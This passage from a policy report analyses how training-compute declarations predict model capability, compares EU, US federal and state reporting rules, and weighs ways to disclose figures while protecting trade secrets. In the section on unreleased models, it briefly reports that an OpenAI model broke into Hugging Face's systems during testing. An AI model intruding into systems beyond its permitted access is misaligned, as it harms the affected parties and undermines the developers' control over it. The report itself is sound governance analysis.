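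Adding **total parameters and experts** reverses the order. Model B has 5% of its parameters active, almost the same share as Ling-mini-beta, which matched a dense model with seven times its active parameters. At that ratio, Model B would be equivalent to a dense model with about 360 billion parameters trained on the same tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.878. The range in the table covers savings from 5-fold, at the largest budget used to fit the formula, to 16-fold, which the formula gives at Model B's budget. The older, published Chinchilla constants lower all of these losses by 0.08 to 0.09, but the order still reverses.

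Model B's score range in this row comes from multiplying its pre-training compute by the saving of about sevenfold before using the regression, which gives a midpoint of 79%. It is easy to use the wrong compute figure in the regression. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches its 671 billion total parameters. Its 37 billion active parameters would give about 10^24.5. If they treated other mixtures of experts the same way, the regression needs compute based on total parameters. For Model B that is 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives a midpoint of 84%. Compute based on active parameters, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, gives 67% without the saving.

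**Unique tokens.** Training on the data four times raises Model B's predicted loss by at most about 0.002, even if the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues applies to all one trillion parameters. The unique-token count would matter much more if the 120 trillion tokens came from 40 passes over 3 trillion. The predicted loss would then rise by 0.006 under the effective-data formula, and overfitting could raise it further.

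**Measured loss and checkpoint scores.** Measured losses can now replace the predicted ones. Model B's loss is 0.004 bits per byte lower than Model A's, or about 0.012 per token, which is close to the difference implied by the sevenfold saving. Extrapolating the checkpoint scores to the end of pre-training gives about 70% for Model A and 77% for Model B. The error margin in the table is 4 points either way, about the average error that Bhagia and colleagues found over much longer extrapolations.

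The headline alone places each model anywhere between 50% and 91%. With all the fields up to the end of pre-training, each range narrows to 8 points and Model B is probably ahead.

### Finding the highest score a model could reach

These estimates describe the models at the end of pre-training. For a finished model, the reader may also want to know the best score that post-training could achieve. Zhang and colleagues estimated this by fitting an S-shaped curve, for each benchmark, to the 98th-percentile score of post-trained models at each level of pre-training compute. They avoided the highest score because it tends to rise as more people build models, even if the methods stay the same.

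| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied, difficult reasoning | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about long texts | 54% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% |

Model A had 50 times this much pre-training compute and Model B had 36 times. The largest base models that Zhang and colleagues list have about 72 billion parameters, so a boundary at 5 × 10^25 FLOP is probably an extrapolation. One way to extrapolate is to start from 56% on MMLU-Pro and add the gain that Mertens and colleagues estimate for each tenfold increase in compute. Their estimate is 0.789 in log-odds for all models and 0.467 for large models from major developers. This gives a ceiling of 73–82%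 for Model A and 72–81% for Model B. Combining the two studies is a judgement, and the result is only a rough guide.

Model A's declared 72% is just below its range. Model B's 83% is above its range, so the test that Erben and colleagues propose would mark it for investigation. But the declaration also describes Model B's experts, and with their sevenfold saving the model is comparable to a dense model with 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That raises the ceiling to 79–89%, which includes 83%. A regulator that knew only the headline compute figure, or only the active parameters, would have opened an investigation without cause.

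Compute predicts mathematical capability much less reliably. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period they studied, which ended in March 2026. Over the same period, the attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training also raises scores much more in mathematics and instruction following than on MMLU-Pro.

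For these skills the reader should rely on the reinforcement learning record. The levelling curve of Khatri and colleagues fits Model B's four results with a ceiling of 90%. On this curve, doubling the reinforcement learning compute would raise the share of tasks solved from 81% to 85%. Model A has no such record, and its 61% in mathematics is weak evidence of what it could do after similar training. Its base model is only slightly weaker than Model B's, so a cautious reader would assume that reinforcement learning could close much of the gap.

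The declared sizes also indicate how much each model can do with a fixed amount of compute. Ignoring attention, Model B needs about 10^11 FLOP to generate a token and Model A needs 8 × 10^11. A user who can recognise a correct answer could therefore let Model B make eight attempts at a problem with the compute Model A uses for one.

### Ranking the fields by the uncertainty they remove

The table below shows how much uncertainty each group of fields can remove, expressed as a factor of pre-training compute. A factor of 6 means that, without those fields, two models that look the same could differ in capability as much as if one had six times the pre-training compute of the other.

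| Fields | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss and checkpoint scores | Part of 41 | Spread fitted by Mertens and colleagues; the part removed is a judgement |
| Total parameters and experts | 5 to 16 | Formula of Tian and colleagues |
| Active parameters and tokens | 6 | Calculated from the corrected Chinchilla formula, for ratios from 16 to 2,000 |
| Data mixture and filtering | 2 to 3 | Experiments by Li and colleagues with 6.9 billion parameters |
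| Compute for each stage | 2 | Judgement that pre-training took at least half |
| Unique tokens | 1.04 for 4 passes, 1.8 for 40 | Effective-data formula |
| Chips, days and utilisation | 1.4 | Average gap between the two counting methods |

The factors overlap, so a reader can't simply multiply them. If the reader trusts the measured loss, the fields for parameters, experts and unique tokens add little to the prediction. Those fields are still needed to check whether the loss is believable and to work out how much compute the model takes to run. The hardware records come last because they hardly affect the prediction, but without them an inspector would have nothing to compare with power meter readings or a cloud provider's logs.

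Post-training is not in the table because its effect has no fixed equivalent in pre-training compute. Post-training would rank low for MMLU-Pro and probably first for mathematics. Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold spread in efficiency on MATH Level 5, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, even though they left out reasoning models.

Some uncertainty about capability remains even when every field is filled in. Compute explained 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across the 809 models, and release date and developer explained another 21%. The other 47% came from differences between individual models, including training methods their developers may never have described. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best-scoring models' performance to compute, but that figure reflects a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute between the first and last of those models. It doesn't help distinguish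 between two models with the same headline compute figure.

The fits also go out of date. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements in methods were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between their first period (ending September 2023) and their last (ending March 2025). Another gain of that size would raise the midpoint for Model A from 69% to 81%. But almost all of the measured gain had appeared by the middle period, so the reader can't assume a steady rate. New kinds of training can change the trend too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and reports that the index's highest value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index is also useful for models like B, whose 97% on MATH Level 5 leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

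No training record can cover what users add later, such as tools or software that divides a long task among several copies of the model. A regulator worried about misuse would still need to test the model with the tools an attacker would use.

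## What EU and US rules ask developers to report

Models A and B were each trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only half the 10^26 FLOP threshold that US rules have used since 2023. Their developers would therefore have to give EU regulators a FLOP figure and some of the supporting facts. California's law would not apply to either model, and even above 10^26 FLOP it doesn't require developers to report how much compute they used.

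These rules use compute mainly to decide which developers have legal duties. The threshold must therefore be easy to apply and usable before a model is finished. Only some of the EU documents also ask for the other facts needed to predict capability.

### The two EU thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which has no direct measure. The European Commission concluded that it could not list every ability such a model must have, and that the many companies unsure of their status needed a simple test. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. The Commission raised the compute threshold after a public consultation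 because some of its original examples were research models from academic and non-profit groups.

The test has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose.

The higher threshold appears in *Article 51*, an unofficial copy of the law published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That standard rises with each generation of models, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, which the act requires it to do when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

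LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update as of April, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. As more models pass the threshold, it becomes less useful to the Commission for identifying the strongest ones.

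### What a notification contains

The European Commission's *Article 52* (official online text, as amended up to 27 July 2026) requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep tracking the total during training and after release, since later work on the model could take it over the threshold.

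The notification can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The developers of Models A and B would both report 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could tell the models apart only if the descriptions gave more detail, such as the parameter and token counts used in the 6ND rule.

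A developer that contests the classification of its model has to provide much more. It should include actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from a scaling analysis. The Commission also strongly advises it to add other facts that affect ability:

- the architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples and how the developer selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
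- the expected context length and use of tools.

This is the closest the EU rules come to a declaration designed for predicting capability. But the Commission receives it only from developers who have a reason to make their model look weak. The developer of a stronger model can accept the classification and send the FLOP figure instead.

The Commission also considers how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission accepts the developer's argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but doesn't require it to publish their compute.

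### Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form

Most of the facts a reader needs are in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

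The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, another unofficial copy of the law, lists the minimum that developers must document. This includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and training methods, and the type, origin, amount and processing of the data. Developers must also report the computation, training time and energy. For a model with systemic risk, they must add evaluation results and, where applicable, descriptions of adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

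The *Model Documentation Form* has specific fields for the items on this list that apply to every model. It is part of a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance with the documentation rules in some other way.

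The table shows the fields most relevant to compute and capability. How precise each answer is depends on who receives it. Downstream companies are those that build the model into their own products.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training data, with its unit | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not provided |
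| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Not provided |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not provided |
| Method of estimating compute | Description | Description | Not provided |
| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Not provided |
| Inference compute | FLOP for a stated task, to two significant figures | The same | Not provided |
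| Training process | About 400 words | The same | Not provided |
| Architecture | About 20 words | The same | The same |
| Model dependencies | Names and versions | The same | The same |

Developers send downstream companies a version of the documentation without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to ask for its version, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the code, a request may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Developers who sign the code keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so the AI Office can ask how a model's entries have changed.

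The rounding makes a large difference to national authorities, because a compute figure of "10^25" could mean anything from 1.0 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. For a developer of median efficiency, the formula of Mertens and colleagues gives MMLU-Pro scores from 57% to 73% over that range.

### What the AI Office could infer about Models A and B

The form has no field for active parameters, the number of parameters that process each token. The AI Office can estimate this number by dividing the reported training compute by six times the reported number of tokens, if all the compute went into pre-training.

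For Model A, the developer would enter 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and 2.1 × 10^13 tokens, which gives an estimate of 397 billion parameters. This is close to the declared total of 400 billion, so the model is probably dense. For Model B, the developer would enter the same compute and 1.2 × 10^14 tokens, which gives 69 billion. The declared total is 1 trillion parameters, so the model must be a mixture of experts. The estimate is higher than the true count of 50 billion active parameters because the form combines pre-training and reinforcement learning in one total.

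A larger problem is that there are no separate fields for unique tokens and repeated passes, so Model B's developer could reasonably enter its 30 trillion unique tokens instead of the 120 trillion it processed. The same calculation would then give 278 billion active parameters, more than five times the true number. The reader would think Model B is much less sparse than it is and underestimate how much compute its experts save.

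**Chip-days.** Model A's run took 1.46 million H800-days, which a developer may round to 1 × 10^6. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed, the rounded figure implies a utilisation of 59% instead of the true 40%. The form has no fields for utilisation or number format, so a reader can't identify the cause. A second significant figure would remove most of this error, and developers may provide one.

**Ancestry.** Under model dependencies, developers list only the general-purpose models they modified or fine-tuned that were already on the market. The distilled student in the earlier family tree started from random weights, so its entry would be "N/A". The merged model's entry would also be "N/A" if its developer had never released the base or the two branches. Elsewhere on the form, developers describe the models they used to generate synthetic data. This would cover a teacher that wrote training text,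 but it is less clear that they would mention one that supplied only probabilities.

Annex XI partly fills these gaps for models with systemic risk, because the AI Office can ask for their evaluation results. The gaps matter more while a model is still in training.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation and notification duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation of 20 July sets out how the Commission will evaluate models, including through programming interfaces, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). Developers of models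 on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes questions about protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv mentions no questions about training compute. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

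Unreleased models are harder to cover. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. However, the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if the developer uses it internally for work essential to a service for others. The guidelines also expect notifications before training ends, but the AI Office may know that a developer is training a very large model without yet having a right to its documentation.

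The European Parliament and EU governments amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The text of 27 July 2026 still includes the documentation and notification duties.

The Commission's guidelines have probably not changed since 2025 either. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives their date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown gives 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but describes guidelines with the same purpose and the same 10^23 threshold, so the July date is most likely a typo for 2025.

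### Federal rules in the United States

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

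In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. A company would have had to report if it planned a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months. The rule also covered computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H800s at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

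The cluster reports would have given the government a separate record of how much training a company could do, to compare with the company's reports on its models. But a company would at first have reported only that it met one of the thresholds. The department would then have sent questions on listed topics, which did not include the exact FLOP total, the parameter count or the token count.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. In December 2025 he signed another order telling the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. That order contained no compute threshold and did not itself require developers to report anything.

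### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model with the same phrase as the 2023 order. The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to an earlier model, so a developer who continues training an existing model must add the new compute to the old, as under the Commission's rules. But the law provides no formula or margin of error, and its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so two developers could calculate different totals for the same model.

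The law also covers a developer that has started a run and intends to pass 10^26 operations, so the developer has to estimate the total in advance, but it doesn't have to publish the estimate. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the types of output and the intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The public can conclude that a covered model used more than 10^26 operations, but can't tell whether it used 1.1 × 10^26 or 10^27.

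New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, so it would have applied to some small models. Later amendments moved the act closer to California's law, which focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports.

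Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, explicitly includes development among the activities that trigger regulation, according to Huxiu, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws begin when a developer deploys a model. Huxiu also describes annual third-party audits as an indirect way to supervise what happens before release. An auditor could examine compute records that a developer never publishes, but the audit would help predict capabilities only if it also covered the parameters, data and loss.

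### Which fields each rule covers

The table compares the fields of a full declaration with three EU documents and California's law. "If contesting" means that the Commission expects or advises developers to provide the information when they argue that their model poses no systemic risk. Annex XI is binding, but the form is voluntary. The form's column shows the AI Office's version.

| Field | EU notification | Annex XI | EU form | California SB 53 |
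|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | Required | Required | Included | Only decides who is covered |
| Method of counting | Required | Not named | Included | Missing |
| FLOP for each stage | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Total parameters | If contesting | Required | Included | Missing |
| Active parameters and experts | Only as part of the architecture | Only as part of the architecture | Only as part of the architecture | Missing |
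| Size of the training data | If contesting | Required | Included, but unclear on repeats | Missing |
| Unique tokens and passes | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Data sources and filtering | If contesting | Required | Described in words | Missing |
| Chip-days | Missing | Only training time | Included | Missing |
| Utilisation and number format | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
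| Energy | Missing | Required | Included | Missing |
| Earlier models | Missing | Missing | Only released models that the developer modified | Missing |
| Final loss | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Small runs and checkpoints | Scaling forecasts, if contesting | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Test results | If contesting | Required for systemic risk | Missing | Summaries of risk assessments, from large developers |

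No column has a separate field for active parameters, unique tokens, FLOP for each stage or final loss, which are four of the facts that matter most for prediction. A developer may mention some of them when it describes the architecture and training process, but it could fill in every field correctly without reporting any of them.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide who is covered. A company can estimate its total from its plans and know early whether it needs to prepare. If the rule also depended on loss, the company would not know its status until late in training, and it could dispute the choice of test text. The threshold also doesn't have to rank Models A and B, since both are far enough above 10^25 FLOP for the Commission to want a closer look. The Commission can then ask for more documents or test the models itself.

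When a developer notifies the Commission before training, there is no finished model to test. The most helpful information would be the planned parameters, tokens and compute for each stage, along with the losses of any small runs. The developer normally has these figures already because it needs them to plan the run.

The Commission could add some of the missing fields without a new law. Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology changes and set common methods for measuring compute and energy, so that documentation is comparable and verifiable. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the need for standard methods, especially for complex architectures. Even a short instruction to count every pass over the data and list active parameters next to the total would remove the largest ambiguity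 in Model B's form.

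## Declaring enough without revealing the training recipe

Extra fields would help a regulator tell Model A from Model B, but they would also reveal more of each developer's methods. Many of those methods are trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. Model B's expert structure may cut the compute its developer needs by a factor of 5 to 16, and a competitor that copied the design could save as much.

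However, some of the most useful fields for prediction are of little use to a competitor. The measured loss and checkpoint scores can remove more uncertainty than any other field, and they show how well the training worked without describing how the developer did it.

### What each field reveals

| Field | What a competitor learns | What outsiders can already infer |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Size of the budget | Often a rough figure, from benchmark scores |
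| Total and active parameters | Roughly what the model costs to run | Exact numbers from published weights; otherwise rough limits from speed and price |
| Expert structure | A design that saves compute | Everything from published weights; otherwise little |
| Tokens processed | How far the developer overtrains | A good estimate, if FLOP and active parameters are known |
| Data mixture and filtering | Which data is worth collecting | Little, even from published weights |
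| Reinforcement learning tasks and rewards | How to reproduce large gains in subjects such as mathematics | Little about the method, though a rival can train on the model's answers |
| Small runs | How quickly the developer's methods improve with compute | Almost nothing |
| Final loss | How good the base model is | The exact value, if the base model's weights are public |
| Chips and duration | Size of the cluster | Known to the cloud provider, if there is one |

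A closed model's generation speed limits how many active parameters it can have, because the chips have to read every active parameter from memory to generate a token. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second for one user, on eight H800s with 8-bit weights. Together the chips can read 26.8 trillion bytes per second, or 268 billion bytes per token, so the model has at most about 268 billion active parameters. But an outsider has to guess the number of chips, and the limit fails if a smaller model drafts several tokens that the large one then checks together.

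At $2 per chip-hour and 15% utilisation, an H800 could generate a million tokens for about $3.00 with Model A and $0.37 with Model B. A price of $3 per million tokens could therefore come from selling Model A at cost or Model B at eight times its cost.

Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers disclose too little. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because the extra compute they use when answering also raises their scores. Keeping the training total secret therefore hides more about a reasoning model than about an ordinary one.

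### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

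Compute was one of the weakest areas, with an average score of 26%. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training runs. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on compute. Five companies disclosed the size of their training data, and none adequately disclosed how much it overlapped with their test questions.

Other counts suggest a similar trend:

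- **The largest models:** Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, compiled in 2025, marks only one total, for Inflection-2, as directly reported. Eight of the models have no numerical estimate at all.
- **Successive releases:** *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 releases on 24 pre-training facts, with an average of 8.9. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3.
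- **Training code:** Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the code used to train them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models.

OpenAI published a long research paper on GPT-3 but withheld GPT-4's architecture and training compute. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes information on later models as scattered across system cards, launch posts and product pages.

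Publishing the weights reveals the parameters and expert structure but not the data. In *What Carries Forward?*, the releases classed as reproducible, with open code and data, scored at least 14 out of 24, while those with only open weights scored at most 10. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

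### Reasons for silence and the replies

Developers have several reasons to disclose little. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in computing infrastructure see it as a competitive advantage. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Some companies cite security. Others object to the work involved, and one told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

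Secrecy is only one reason papers don't state their training compute clearly. According to the article in Communications of the ACM, none of the prize-winning papers at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated its training compute unambiguously, partly because the tools for measuring it are unreliable.

Wan and colleagues reply that companies in the same market make very different choices. IBM earned every available point for data, compute and training methods. It also published a cost breakdown for its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, the final pre-training run and post-training. Wan and colleagues also note that Anthropic and Google disclose how they protect their weights from theft, even though both cite security when withholding other facts.

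IBM's example shows that disclosure is possible, but not that it would be harmless for a leading developer. A $10 million model has fewer secrets worth copying than one that costs hundreds of times more. Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure for the models thought to have used the most compute.

A legal duty can change these incentives, as it did when MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending in order to list their shares.

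### Five ways to limit what a declaration reveals

| Method | What stays secret | Cost in accuracy | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges and rounding | Exact values, unless other fields reveal them | Depends on the width of the range | In use on the EU form |
| Confidential filing | Everything, from competitors and the public | None for the regulator | In use in the EU |
| Independent examiner | Everything except a published estimate | Small, if readers trust the examiner | Feasible, but the EU and US rules described above don't require such an estimate |
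| Cryptographic commitment | Everything, until the developer opens it | Total before opening, none afterwards | Standard technology |
| Proofs and secure hardware | Everything except the confirmed statement | Depends on the statement | Simple proofs are available; secure hardware for large training runs is still in development |

Article 78 of the AI Act imposes duties of confidentiality and protects trade secrets. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, these protections cover everything that developers send to the AI Office or national authorities, and each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose. Casper and colleagues compare itemised compute reports to the financial records that companies already file with governments, but acknowledge that sharing sensitive information creates a security risk. An office that held every leading developer's training recipes would be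 an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce the risk by storing only the figures it needs and inspecting the rest on the developer's premises.

**An independent examiner** would see the full declaration and publish only an estimate, such as 73–81% on MMLU-Pro for Model B's base model. The estimate would draw on every field, but readers couldn't recalculate it when a better formula appeared, so the examiner would have to keep the records and update it.

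The examiner also has to be careful about which results to publish together. If readers knew Model A's total FLOP and its exact predicted loss, they could use the corrected Chinchilla formula to narrow its size, assuming it is a dense model, to about 400 billion or 1.3 trillion parameters. They could probably rule out one of these from the model's speed. Publishing a range of scores instead would reveal much less.

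**Commitments.** A developer can fix its figures now and reveal them later:

1. The developer adds a long random number to each field of the declaration.
2. It calculates a hash of each result and gives the hashes to the reader.
3. Later, it reveals a field and its random number to an inspector.
4. The inspector calculates the hash again. If it matches, the developer has not changed the field.

The random number is essential because a FLOP total given to two significant figures has only 270 possible values between 10^24 and 10^27. Without it, a competitor could hash them all and find the match. Separate hashes let the developer reveal, for example, the token count without revealing the data mixture.

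The EU form already has a place for a secure hash of a model's files, as evidence of authenticity. A hash proves only that nobody changed an entry after it was hashed. A false figure can have a valid hash, so hashes are most useful when an inspector may later examine the original records.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that hidden numbers meet a condition without revealing them. Model A's developer could commit to its parameter and token counts and prove that 6ND is below 10^26. The proof would take little computation, but it would not show that the numbers describe the real training run. Proving every operation of the run in the same way would take far more computation than the run itself.

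**Secure hardware** could connect the proof to the run. The processors that Petrie and Aarne would use to count FLOP could also check a claim automatically, so auditors would never see the details of the model. Their design goals include deployment by 2027 and, as a rough guide, an added cost of only 1–2%. Building the processors into new chips would be the most secure option but the slowest. Adding separate devices to existing chips would be faster.

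The quickest option is to run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. In 2025, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were using this method to develop records of model training. Existing hardware has limited security, so the method is better suited to a regulator who can also inspect the building than to a rival who can't.

### What a parameter range costs in accuracy

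On the EU form, Model A's 400 billion parameters fall in the 100 to 500 billion range. The table shows how this range affects the loss predicted by the corrected Chinchilla formula, for a reader who knows that the model is dense and that almost all of its compute went into pre-training.

| What the reader knows about Model A | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Exact parameters and FLOP | 1.890 |
| Parameter range and exact FLOP | 1.889–1.906 |
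| Parameter range, tokens to one significant figure and FLOP to the order of magnitude | 1.885–1.920 |

If the developer declares the exact FLOP, the parameter range leaves an uncertainty of 0.017 in loss. That is equivalent to a 3.4-fold difference in compute for a compute-optimal model, or about 5 MMLU points at the earlier rate of 3 points per 0.01. The last row shows what a national authority would receive from the form, and its range is twice as wide.

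A reader who had the FLOP and token counts to two significant figures could use the 6ND rule to estimate the parameter count, so declaring only a range for it would hide almost nothing. To keep one of these three numbers secret, a developer also has to declare at least one of the others less precisely.

Model B's 1 trillion parameters fall in the form's range of 500 billion to 1 trillion. If the reader knew that 50 billion were active, giving this range instead of the exact total would widen the estimated saving from the model's mixture-of-experts design only from 5–16-fold to about 4–16-fold. Without the active count, the range would be much less useful. The form's top range, above 1 trillion, has no upper limit, so the estimated saving for a slightly larger model would be very uncertain.

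If the declaration includes a loss measured under supervision, hiding the exact size makes capability predictions only slightly less accurate. Only the examiner or regulator then needs to know the size, to check the FLOP total.

### Declarations between rival states

Within one country, a cloud provider might verify how a developer uses its chips, but Petrie and Aarne point out that rival states may have no intermediary they all trust to keep their secrets. Petrie and Aarne therefore want secure hardware to have an open design that each side can inspect for hidden surveillance. Changes to the hardware's rules would need approval from parties named in advance. Devices that can be added to existing chips would be especially useful for countries that can't buy the newest ones.

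A detailed declaration could also help the rival catch up. Suppose the rival learned from it how to build a mixture-of-experts model that cut its compute needs sevenfold. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the rival's capacity grew at that rate, the design would save it about 20 months of growth. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers have already published much about mixtures of experts. Unpublished data filters or reinforcement learning methods could be more valuable.

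Declaring a result can help a rival even if the method stays secret. If a state declares that reinforcement learning used 28% of its compute and greatly improved its model, the rival learns where to use its own compute. High scores might also persuade the rival to speed up, while low scores might reassure it or reveal a weakness.

Hardware figures reveal much less about the method. If Model B's developer were a state that declared only 20,000 H800s running for 101 days, a utilisation of 20–60% would imply between 3.5 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The rival could compare the number of chips with its own intelligence on chip purchases and electricity use. But knowing the total to within a factor of three would do little to help the rival predict ability, since even an exact total only narrowed the prediction for Model B's MMLU-Pro score to between 50% and 91%.

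To narrow that range, the states could agree on tests and declare only broad score bands. Each could commit to a full declaration before either reveals anything, and they could then reveal matching fields one at a time. Neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's, and either could stop if the other refused to continue. The states would still need a way to check that the tested model is the strongest one. Until they have hardware that both trust, hardware totals and broad score bands are the most they can exchange without revealing much of the recipe.
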